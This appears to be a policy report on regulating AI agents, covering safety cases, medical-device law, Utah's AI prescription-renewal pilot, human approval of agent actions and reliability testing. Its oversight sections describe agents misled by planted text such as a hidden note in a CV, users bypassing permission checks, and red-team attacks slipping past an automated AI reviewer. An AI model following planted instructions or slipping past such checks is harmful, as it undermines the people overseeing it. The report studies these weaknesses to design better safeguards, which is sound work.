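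The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it would not cover a humanoid in a shop or a home. Workplaces are a sensible place to start because employers can train staff and fence off areas. A humanoid that keeps its balance can still cause harm, for example by leaving medicine within a child's reach when told to tidy up. Buyers will therefore need evidence of how the general model interprets instructions, as well as a certificate for the body. UN experts think delivery robots may eventually need their own vehicle category, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

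### What general-purpose agents can borrow from cars

The safety case is the easiest part of driving law to reuse. A company whose agent maintains hospital servers could claim that the agent cannot destroy patient records beyond recovery. It could support the claim with tests of the agent's permissions, attempts to mislead the agent with planted text, and a timed restoration of the records from backup. A data recorder, monitoring after launch, and a planned safe stop would also work much as they do for cars. The safe stop matters because an agent that freezes halfway through moving a database can leave the hospital with two incomplete copies.

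The operational design domain is much harder to copy, and its nearest equivalent is the agent's action-space. IMDA separates tools that work only in a closed environment from those that reach a company's internal systems or outside services, and a deployer could use these categories as rough boundaries. The inventory of external actions that Nannini and colleagues recommend would add detail. An agent that pays invoices from 40 approved suppliers, in one currency and up to a set amount, would then have a domain that an inspector could check.

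A list of tools does not do this for an open-ended agent. A car can usually detect snow or the edge of its map, but an agent has no equally reliable way to tell that a familiar website now contains an attacker's instructions. Roads also change slowly, whereas a deployer can connect a new tool in a minute. A car does one job inside its area, while someone can ask a computer-use agent to do almost anything with the accounts it can reach. Household robots have the same difficulty, since a perfect map of the kitchen would not have shown whether it was safe to close the microwave.

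For robots and general-purpose agents, a useful domain would have to cover permitted tasks as well as places, and software outside the model would have to enforce as much of it as possible. A provider that cannot describe such a domain should not be able to offer its agent as a finished product for high-stakes work. A deployer could still narrow the agent to one job and make the safety case for that job.

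Comparing an agent with a competent human also works better for one specific job than for everything the agent does. Regulators can count a vehicle's crashes per million miles, and a crash is usually obvious. Office work has no standard unit, and a company may never notice that an agent has leaked a file. But the company can compare an invoice agent's wrong payments with those of its clerks if it checks both equally carefully.

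## What rules suit agents that act in medical care?

Regulators should let a medical agent act alone only on a short list of decisions it has already handled well under doctors' review, and add to the list as evidence comes in. Utah is trying something close to this with repeat prescriptions. In its results so far, the company's own doctors usually agree with the agent, which is encouraging but doesn't show that patients do well. Medical device law is harder to adapt because it mostly assumes a fixed product with one purpose.

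### From booking appointments to renewing prescriptions

An agent that books a clinic's appointments is doing office work, but it makes a medical judgement when it decides who can wait. Giving someone with chest pain a slot in three weeks, for example, would be a bad medical judgement. Billing agents can also affect care. An agent that picks a diagnosis code for an insurance claim may leave that code in the patient's record, where another doctor later relies on it. With one more permission, the same agent could order a blood test, and with another it could renew a prescription based on the result.

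In the United States, the EU and the UK, whether software is a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends it to do. The table shows the likely answer for each step.

| What the agent does | Device in the US? | Device in the EU? | Device in the UK? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books visits and sends bills | No | No | No |
| Writes up a consultation | Usually not | Depends on how much it interprets | Probably, if it writes summaries with generative AI |
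| Suggests a treatment to a doctor | Not if the doctor can check the reasoning | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests a treatment to a patient | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Orders tests or renews prescriptions alone | Probably, but this is in dispute | Yes | Yes |

In 2016, the US Congress excluded scheduling, billing and some decision support for clinicians from the definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, updated its guidance on this in 2026. According to *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, a summary by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, decision support stays exempt only if clinicians can independently review and understand its recommendations. An agent that renews a prescription without waiting for a doctor cannot meet that condition.

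Under EU law, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment normally needs an assessment by an outside body. The UK also considers the software's purpose, but its older classification rules still let the makers of much medical software certify it themselves. Under NHS England's 2025 guidance, a note-taking tool that only transcribes is treated as administrative, but one that writes summaries with AI is probably a medical device. An agent in an English clinic can therefore become a medical device even though its work still looks clerical.

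### Why a fixed approval fits an agent badly

A regulator that approves a device normally judges one version of it against one stated purpose. That works for software that looks for cancer in breast scans, because the maker can test it on thousands of scans with known outcomes. An agent that renews 190 different drugs has to consider 17,955 possible pairs, as well as the patient's age, kidney function and other illnesses, so tests can cover only a sample. The company that makes the underlying model may also replace it a few months later.

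A *predetermined change control plan* deals with part of this problem. The maker describes in advance which changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what could go wrong. If the regulator approves the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes without applying again. The FDA has had clear legal authority to approve such plans since 2022, and Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* lists further guidance on them among the agency's priorities for 2026. The UK, US and Canadian regulators agreed in 2023 that these plans should be focused and bounded. The EU AI Act also allows for changes that the provider planned for in its original assessment.

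For a prescribing agent, a plan might let the maker add a second blood pressure drug once doctors had reviewed 500 renewals of the first and found no more than an agreed number of errors. A plan could not guarantee how an untested new model would behave, but it could require the maker to repeat all the tests before switching and to return to the old model if the results were worse.

### Where the regulators stand

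The FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices on 18 August 2026, after two meetings of its digital health advisory committee, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The paper is not guidance and changes no policy. It also leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to do what it describes, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

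The paper suggests rating each function on two scales: how independently it acts, from giving neutral information to taking fully autonomous action, and how serious a wrong output would be. An agent that renews both hay fever tablets and blood thinners would score the same on independence for each, but very differently on consequences. Rating each function separately is therefore better than giving the whole product a single rating. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports the two scales in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but wants the FDA to refine them and use them to decide how much evidence a maker must supply.

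According to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), the paper also covers agents and a "competency-based" review before sale. Such a review would resemble a doctor's exams more than a test of every possible output. It also comes close to licensing a practitioner, which is the states' job in the United States. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports doubts about the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work. Another topic is device master files, which would let a model provider give the FDA confidential details of its model. Every device maker using the model could then refer to the file.

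According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. This is the riskiest idea in the paper, because monitoring works only if somebody connects the harm to the agent. A patient who bleeds three weeks after a wrong prescription renewal will probably go to a hospital that doesn't know an agent was involved. To make this change safely, the FDA would first need to require makers to check hospital records, or at least follow up with patients.

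The FDA had received more than 500 comments, with widely differing views, by the autumn, according to *GenAI*, a report by RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists. As of July 2026, the FDA had not authorised any AI chatbot.

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs the AI Airlock, a testing programme for medical AI, and in 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports from an October 2026 conference that US and UK officials were both still developing frameworks better suited to generative AI. Until the MHRA has such a framework, ordinary device rules apply to medical agents in the UK.

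In the EU, the Digital Omnibus took machinery out of the AI Act's direct product route but left medical devices in it. An agent that needs an outside assessment under device law must therefore also meet the Act's high-risk duties from 2 August 2028, and one assessor can check both sets of requirements together. Makers complain of double regulation, and in December 2025 the Commission proposed a separate reform that would move medical devices out of the direct route as well. Device law still applies to these agents while the Act's duties are postponed.

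### How Utah lets an agent renew prescriptions

Utah can waive state rules for a limited time so that companies can test AI. In January 2026, a company called Doctronic used such a waiver to launch an agent that renews prescriptions for Utah residents. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties had signed the previous October for 12 months, with one extension possible. A renewal works like this:

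1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The agent checks a national pharmacy database. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, a doctor takes over.
3. The agent asks about the patient's condition, side effects, allergies, recent tests and other medicines.
4. It renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days and sends the prescription to a pharmacy, or refers the patient to a doctor.

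The agent may not prescribe a new drug, change a treatment or renew controlled substances. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a doctor.

Doctors' review lightens in three stages. For the first 250 patients, a doctor must approve each renewal before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 1,000, doctors review every renewal after the pharmacy receives it. After that, they check 5–10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second stage as checking only 10% of cases, which would be much weaker than the signed terms.

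The agreement names the measures doctors and officials will review, such as how often doctors agree with the agent, but sets no pass mark for any of them. The final stage may also miss rare errors. If the agent handled 10,000 renewals a month and made a dangerous mistake in one of every 1,000, a 5% sample would contain one such mistake every two months on average. Doctors would use their time better by reviewing every renewal for blood thinners and very few for hay fever tablets.

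### Which drugs, and who pays for mistakes

The list covers about 190 common drugs for long-term conditions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) explains that the list leaves out injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. On this basis, the office decided that Doctronic need not obtain a patient's full medical record, but should encourage patients to share it or have a free video appointment, and record why any patients decline. Requiring the full record could have shut out many of the people the programme is for, since about 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider.

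The office's case is weaker than it looks, because the list evidently still includes some drugs for which a doctor would want recent test results. The office's memo gives kidney tests as an example of the useful information in a full record and names metformin, a diabetes drug on the list, as one for which they matter. The office later proposed a blood test within 30 days of the first renewal for chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug also on the list.

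The memo also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and adding safeguards for three drugs that prevent blood clots. Before renewing any of these three, the agent would ask about bleeding, new painkillers and planned operations, and would refer the patient to a doctor if any answer was yes. The first renewal would last only 30 days, and a doctor would have to see the patient at about day 90.

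According to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy that covers its AI. The agreement requires the company to have adequate financial resources but does not expressly require insurance. Doctronic's terms of service denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months' fees. The office told the company to drop both terms for renewals. A regulator should settle such terms before patients sign up.

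### What the first results show

In May, Utah published results from the first five months of its pilot. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the agent recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases and referred the rest to a doctor. The reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the others. After a second doctor reviewed those, at least one of the two doctors had accepted the renewal in 97% of cases. Doctors found 31% of the agent's referrals too cautious.

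At these rates, 1,000 requests would produce 720 recommended renewals, of which about 22 would satisfy neither doctor. Once doctors no longer approve each renewal, nobody would stop those 22, though they are not necessarily dangerous. The sample was small, and the reviewers worked for Doctronic. They relied on information the agent had gathered, so a doctor could agree with the agent and still miss a stomach ulcer it had failed to ask about.

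An earlier update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reports no serious safety incidents after about three months. Outside testers found weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit, though the office thinks the safeguards make harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. The state has since begun an independent evaluation, according to State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board.

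### Doctors' objections and the state's replies

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the programme's immediate suspension. They had learned of it only after it went live. They argued that every renewal requires a fresh review of the dose, side effects and other medicines, and that patients who skip this may stay on outdated treatment for years. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), the board's chair, Alan Smith, gave the example of a patient on blood thinners who develops an ulcer.

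The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) replied that a doctor still approved every renewal, that the agent asked the questions a doctor would, and that medical specialists had vetted the plan. These were fair reasons not to suspend the first stage, but they do not answer the objection to the final stage, in which a patient could receive a renewal that no doctor sees. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

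The state's better argument is that ordinary care is often no more thorough. Busy clinics approve renewals from a queue, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without asking the prescriber. But the office acknowledges that a pharmacist talks to the patient in person and may know them, and that missing information matters most in long-term illness.

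The American College of Physicians (2026) objects that agreement rates alone do not prove safety. It wants independent, peer-reviewed evidence on whether the agent misses important problems or serves some groups of patients worse. That is a reasonable condition for the final stage. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes licences for medical AI, attributes the resistance mainly to health workers' economic fears. Doctors and Doctronic both have income at stake, but that does not reduce the patient's risk of an ulcer.

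In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, Mello (2026) credits the pilot with meaningful safeguards but warns mainly of "scope creep", in which a cautious first use leads to much broader ones with less scrutiny. Doctronic already hopes to add injectable drugs. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that by October, Utah also had pilots with three other companies, and two large health systems had signed on. One of the companies, Legion Health, renews prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs. The Utah Department of Commerce requires Legion's agent to hand over to a clinician immediately if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy.

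Utah's director of AI policy can expand Doctronic's programme by approving an amendment in writing, after consulting the licensing division. It would be safer to agree on a plan for changes in advance, because the plan would set out the evidence needed for each new group of drugs before the company had a commercial reason to dispute those requirements.

### What trials in real care have found

The best trials so far tested AI that advises people or sorts their work. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to a system in which AI sent most scans to one radiologist. In results from 2025, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, and the AI group needed 44% fewer readings. In 2026, the researchers reported that 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women had appeared between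 screenings with AI, compared with 1.76 without. That difference could be due to chance, but the results were enough to conclude that AI-supported screening was no worse. Such a clear test was possible partly because the software was a fixed device with one task.

The evidence for general models is weaker. In 2025, the clinic chain Penda Health and OpenAI studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a model that checked their notes and warned them of possible mistakes. Doctors who later reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians with the model made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Patients in the two groups did not differ significantly in how they said they felt afterwards, so the study is stronger evidence of better decisions than of better health.

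Therabot, a chatbot that treats people directly, is a closer comparison with an agent. In a 2025 trial with 210 adults, symptoms among users with depression fell by an average of 51% over eight weeks, more than in the comparison group. But staff monitored the conversations, and the comparison group was on a waiting list, which is an easy standard to beat. None of these trials evaluated an agent that orders tests or renews prescriptions by itself.

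Test questions are a poor substitute for such a trial. In a randomised study published in 2026, Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios. AI models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people using their normal sources. The models are now old, but the problem probably remains for any agent that relies on patients to mention the right symptoms. In Doctronic's own study of 500 telehealth consultations, its diagnosis matched the doctor's about 80% of the time, but the study used existing records and did not test renewals.

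### Counting the care that patients never get

Keeping agents out of medicine can also harm patients. Medical Economics (2026) quotes the example of someone who runs out of blood pressure pills, can't get an appointment for three weeks and skips doses, which raises the risk of a stroke. Utah's AI office cites an estimate that links missed medication to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States.

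An agent could prevent only some of these. Many people stop taking a drug because of its price or side effects, or forget to take it. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, a figure that includes people who can't afford the medicine.

A regulator needs to compare two kinds of mistake, gaps in treatment and wrong renewals. Suppose 10,000 patients need a renewal and 1,000 would normally go a month without their drug. If an agent cuts that to 200 but renews 20 prescriptions that a doctor would have stopped, the regulator has to weigh 800 avoided gaps against 20 wrong renewals. Neither mistake matters much for a hay fever tablet, but either could be fatal for a blood thinner, because a gap can cause a stroke and a wrong renewal can cause a haemorrhage.

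Utah's results cannot provide these numbers because they don't show what would have happened to the same patients without the agent. The state could find out by randomly offering some applicants an immediate AI renewal and others help getting a normal appointment, then comparing missed doses and hospital visits between the two groups.

Rules for riskier drugs should also avoid leaving patients without their medication. If an agent cannot find a recent blood test for someone on a blood thinner, simply refusing a refill may be the most dangerous response. The agent should refer the patient to a doctor the same day, and the doctor or a pharmacist could supply enough tablets to last until the test.

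## Does human approval make an agent's actions safe?

Human approval stops some harmful actions, but far fewer than most official guidance seems to assume. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a trial in which only 143 of 1,053 testers refused a clearly dangerous command. Approval probably works better when requests are rare and easy to understand, and when the reviewer has enough time and skill to check them. A rule that only requires someone to click "approve" does not ensure these conditions.

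### Four kinds of oversight

A person can approve each action, approve the work at set points, supervise the agent and be able to stop it, or review its actions afterwards. The person needs different things in each case.

| Kind of oversight | Time | Information | Skill | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | A little for every action, all day | What this action will change | Understanding a single command or payment | To refuse the action |
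| Approval at set points | Longer, but at predictable moments | What the agent has done and plans to do next | Judging a plan against its goal | To refuse or change the plan |
| Supervision | Constant attention, mostly with nothing to do | A live view and alarms | Spotting unusual behaviour quickly | To stop the agent without asking a manager |
| Review afterwards | Flexible | Complete logs and the results | Working out what went wrong | To reverse actions and change the agent's permissions |

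Only the first two kinds of oversight put a person between the agent and an irreversible action. A supervisor can stop a slow warehouse robot, but an agent may send a dozen payments before the supervisor has read about the first. Review afterwards suits reversible changes and can reveal patterns that no single action would show. Utah's prescription pilot moves from one kind of oversight to another, with doctors approving every renewal at first and later checking only a sample.

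People can also prevent mistakes before the agent starts. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that software developers set limits in advance and plan the work with the agent, as well as watching it and reviewing the results.

### The cost of approving everything

Suppose an agent proposes 600 actions an hour and each one takes 30 seconds to review. Each hour of the agent's work would then take five hours to review, which would occupy five people full time, without breaks. If the agent ran day and night, a company would need to pay 21 reviewers working 40-hour weeks, and it may well be better off without the agent.

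The simplest solution is to review faster. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had some participants approve or refuse every action in an agent's simulated day. They spent an average of about eight seconds on each. At that speed, two people could easily handle the 600 actions, and a rule that requires approval but sets no minimum review time would allow it.

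An agent's accuracy is not enough to predict how much human review it will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

### What users do with approval requests

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission. This doesn't prove that they are careless, because most requests are probably for safe commands. They are clearly willing to say no, since they reject 39% of the plans that the agent asks them to approve. But Anthropic reports that 62% of users have bypassed permission checks or told the program to stop asking about typed commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed.

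As users gain experience, they approve fewer actions but interrupt the agent more often, with interruptions rising from about 5% of turns to 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to supervising the agent, which is plausible. Its data from other companies' agents are less reassuring, since people seemed to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where an agent has more ways to go wrong. Both figures are upper bounds because the model that classified the calls sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when there was none.

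Fatigue explains some of this behaviour. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described giving up reviewing requests because of time pressure, tiredness or too much information. A long run of approvals may therefore reflect habit more than trust.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request did not make clear what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any instructions.

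### How many errors reviewers catch

*Automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, was a known problem long before agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which Green and Chen asked people to make pretrial decisions about defendants, with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity.

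Anthropic's trial tested whether people asked to approve an agent's actions would refuse a dangerous one. Participants worked on a coding task and did not know which behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a dangerous command, which would not run even if they approved it. Participants refused the command 13.6% of the time, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Those who had already seen 50 or more requests refused it only about 5% of the time.

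Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than an engineer protecting a real database. Still, these caveats are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 14% and 89%.

Regulators should be most worried that people refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands the automated check missed. Requiring both human approval and the automated check would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

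Checking an agent's finished work is a different task from approving its actions, and *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that little is known about whether people who do one carefully also do the other carefully. But reviewers of finished work also miss a lot. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. When the fault passed the basic checks participants could run, they fixed it in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 79% of the failures with a confidence rating, they were confident or very confident that the code met the requirements.

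Beginners fixed 17% of these hidden faults and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though the groups had only six and seven people respectively. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so a company cannot assume that the people who use agents most are its best reviewers.

Reviewers do even worse when an attacker has manipulated the agent. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested 303 people in nine realistic scenarios. In one, participants chose a job candidate with an agent that had read a hidden note in a CV. Only 8.6% of the 303 noticed anything wrong. Technical experts were sometimes easier to deceive, because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its content.

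Results were better in Yan's study, where people asked to approve each action blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond what the user had asked for. The session was short, with only 18 approval requests, and each described the action in plain language. Some of the unrequested actions were also fairly harmless. For example, most participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only about a third let it read private messages.

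*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) compared how 22 people responded to manipulative web designs when they worked alone and when they supervised an agent. Supervisors avoided the manipulation more often in ten of 16 tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. With harmful default settings, the avoidance rate rose from 33% to 80%. However, supervisors reported noticing fewer of the manipulative designs, because they concentrated on what the agent was doing. They often protected themselves by stopping the agent as soon as it did something unexpected, which won't help when a harmful action looks normal.

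### Does a weak safeguard make things worse?

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies require. As a result, the policies give a false sense of security and make faulty or controversial systems look legitimate. They also shift blame away from the agencies and companies responsible for those systems.

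Suppose a benefits office buys an agent that recommends stopping payments, and gives a caseworker ten seconds to approve each decision. The office can tell critics that a human makes every decision, and the supplier can say its product only gives advice. If a wrong recommendation cuts off a family's income, the caseworker may take the blame for a mistake nobody could have found in ten seconds.

A weak check is better than none if it changes nothing else, but Green argues that the office may use the agent more widely because the check is there. If approval stops 14% of wrongful cuts but also leads the office to give the agent twice as many cases, the number of wrongful cuts rises by about 70%.

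Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) offer a better reply in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They describe the evidence as mixed and point to studies in which operators caught a machine's errors. In their view, oversight works if the person has the power to change the outcome, knows enough about the situation, can control their own attention and actions, and wants to reduce the risk. The caseworker may have the power to refuse and want to be careful, but cannot learn enough about a case in ten seconds.

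This shows that Green's evidence is not a case against all human oversight. But it supports his main practical demand that organisations have evidence that people can oversee a system before relying on them to do so. Few approval rules for agents require such evidence.

Anthropic argues that rules should not require approval of every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It would prefer that regulators ask whether people are in a position to monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic benefits commercially when its agents work longer without stopping, but the experiments largely support it on this point. Its alternative also needs evidence, since almost any company that has a way to stop its agent could be described as "in a position to intervene".

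### Fewer and better requests

The simplest remedy is to ask for approval only when an action is irreversible. Anthropic found that 0.8% of the actions taken by its customers' agents were irreversible. At that rate, the agent with 600 actions an hour would need approval for about five of them, and a single reviewer could spend ten minutes on each. IMDA would also require approval for other high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, and for unusual ones, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as normal.

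Safin and Balta distinguish a *checkpoint*, which always stops the agent at a particular step, from *escalation*, in which the agent asks for help when it judges that it should. Escalation can deal with problems nobody predicted, but an agent that has misunderstood its task may see no reason to ask. Payments and deletions therefore need checkpoints. Safin and Balta also suggest having the agent save its changes as drafts, so that a person needs to approve them only when they are about to take effect.

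Reducing the number of requests will not be enough. Even early in a session, before fatigue could explain much, Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands. None of these experiments tested a reviewer who gets five requests an hour and has ten minutes for each, so the benefit of fewer requests and more time is still a reasonable guess.

The approval request also has to be clear. According to IMDA, Tencent's programming agent CodeBuddy explains complex commands and their side effects in plain language. Such an explanation would help with the setup script if it is accurate. But a company should not rely on an explanation written by the agent requesting approval, because that agent may be following planted text.

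A clearer display can help people find an agent's errors faster without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a new display for a computer-use agent, which showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, users found errors faster with the new display, but their overall accuracy did not improve meaningfully. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent with the new display than with the old one. Companies should therefore test a new approval screen with real errors, not just ask users whether they like it.

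Letting users set their own rules in advance has not worked well so far. Another group in Yan's study could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that the agent asked about. They still felt in control, but overall they blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of these actions than people who were asked to approve each action individually.

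### Testing the reviewers

A company can test its reviewers by occasionally showing them a planted harmful request, as Anthropic did, and making sure that nothing happens if they approve it. Over a few months, it would learn what share of these requests each reviewer catches and which kinds they miss. The planted requests need to resemble real ones, because a reviewer who catches an obvious command to delete everything may still miss a payment to a slightly altered account number.

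Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert, but perhaps not for long. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants caught half of the hidden faults that came immediately after an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when they completed one task with correct code in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that an annual test would measure reviewers' performance without doing much to improve it.

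IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions, and how quickly they respond. A low override rate may mean that reviewers approve everything, or that the agent makes very few mistakes. Planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them helps distinguish the two. Setting a target for overrides would be a bad idea, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting harmless requests.

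Response times are more informative. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed a hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they missed it. A reviewer who approves large payments in three seconds is almost certainly not checking them. But forcing reviewers to wait 30 seconds before they can click would only increase the recorded times, not make reviewers check more carefully.

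Companies should avoid measuring effort by how much people type. Participants who fixed hidden faults spent 62% of their time not typing, compared with 43% for the others, probably because they were reading and thinking. Software that flags idle employees could penalise the most careful reviewers.

### A second AI system as reviewer

An AI reviewer can check every action in a moment, and in Anthropic's trial its success rate stayed the same however long the session lasted. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the trial because users chose which mode to use and may have chosen differently for risky tasks.

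AI reviewers also have weaknesses. A reviewer built on the same model as the agent may share its blind spots, and text that misleads one may mislead the other. AI reviewers may be too lenient, as the manager agent in Anthropic's shop was, or lack information that a person would have, such as which patients depend on a server.

Attackers can search for whatever the reviewer misses. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's check with synthetic examples and helped Anthropic strengthen it. The share of attacks that got through fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Deployers therefore need to repeat their tests after every update to the reviewer.

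The usual plan is for the AI reviewer to handle routine actions and refer doubtful ones to a person, though Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. But a referral helps only if the person judges the action well. In a third group in Yan's study, a model correctly referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who then approved 46% of them.

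For the worst actions, the AI reviewer should be able to block them without offering the user an "approve" button. Anthropic's check does this when an agent tries to send secrets outside the company. Users who still want to go ahead must leave the automatic mode or run the command themselves, which is much harder to do by accident.

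## How can a regulator tell whether an agent is reliable enough?

A regulator can judge an agent's reliability by counting its failures over many realistic cases, but for serious harms this takes far more cases than most tests contain. Showing that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 tries takes about 30,000 tries without a failure. Well-known tests of agents often have only a few hundred tasks. The practical answer is to test an agent for one narrow job, surround it with limits that the company can test separately, and give it more to do only as good results accumulate.

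### Capability and reliability

An agent is capable of a task if it can sometimes complete it. It is reliable if it completes the task nearly every time, copes with small changes, and does little damage when it fails.

The best-known measure of capability is the *time horizon* from the evaluator METR. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It then fits a curve of a model's chance of success against the human time. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to 50%. On METR's original chart, horizons doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In May 2026, METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI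 R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that models are still improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

That is very fast progress, but a model still fails half the tasks at its horizon. METR also publishes a horizon for 80% success, which allows one failure in five. It gives no figure for 99%, explaining that this would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. The 80% figure is not separate evidence, because it comes from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% figure. As METR (2026) points out in a January note, better results on the hardest tasks can therefore lower the 80% figure.

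Time horizon estimates are also imprecise. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the estimates by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the rate of progress hardly changed. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculates that raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A rising horizon is a good warning that people will soon give agents longer jobs, but it would be a poor pass mark for approving an agent.

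*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four parts, drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields. Some of the examples here come from the paper.

| Part | What it measures | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeating a task gives the same result | The agent approves a refund on Monday and refuses an identical one on Tuesday |
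| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with small changes | It understands "cancel my subscription" but not "end my plan" |
| Predictability | Whether its stated confidence matches its results | It reports 95% confidence and is right 70% of the time |
| Safety | How often it breaks a rule, and how serious that is | It deletes a customer's record while trying to sort a list |

### The arithmetic of rare failures

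Suppose an agent gets each step of a job right 99% of the time, and the job has 50 steps. If errors are independent and any error makes the job fail, the agent completes about 60% of jobs correctly (0.99⁵⁰). To fail fewer than one job in 10,000, it would have to get fewer than about one step in 500,000 wrong.

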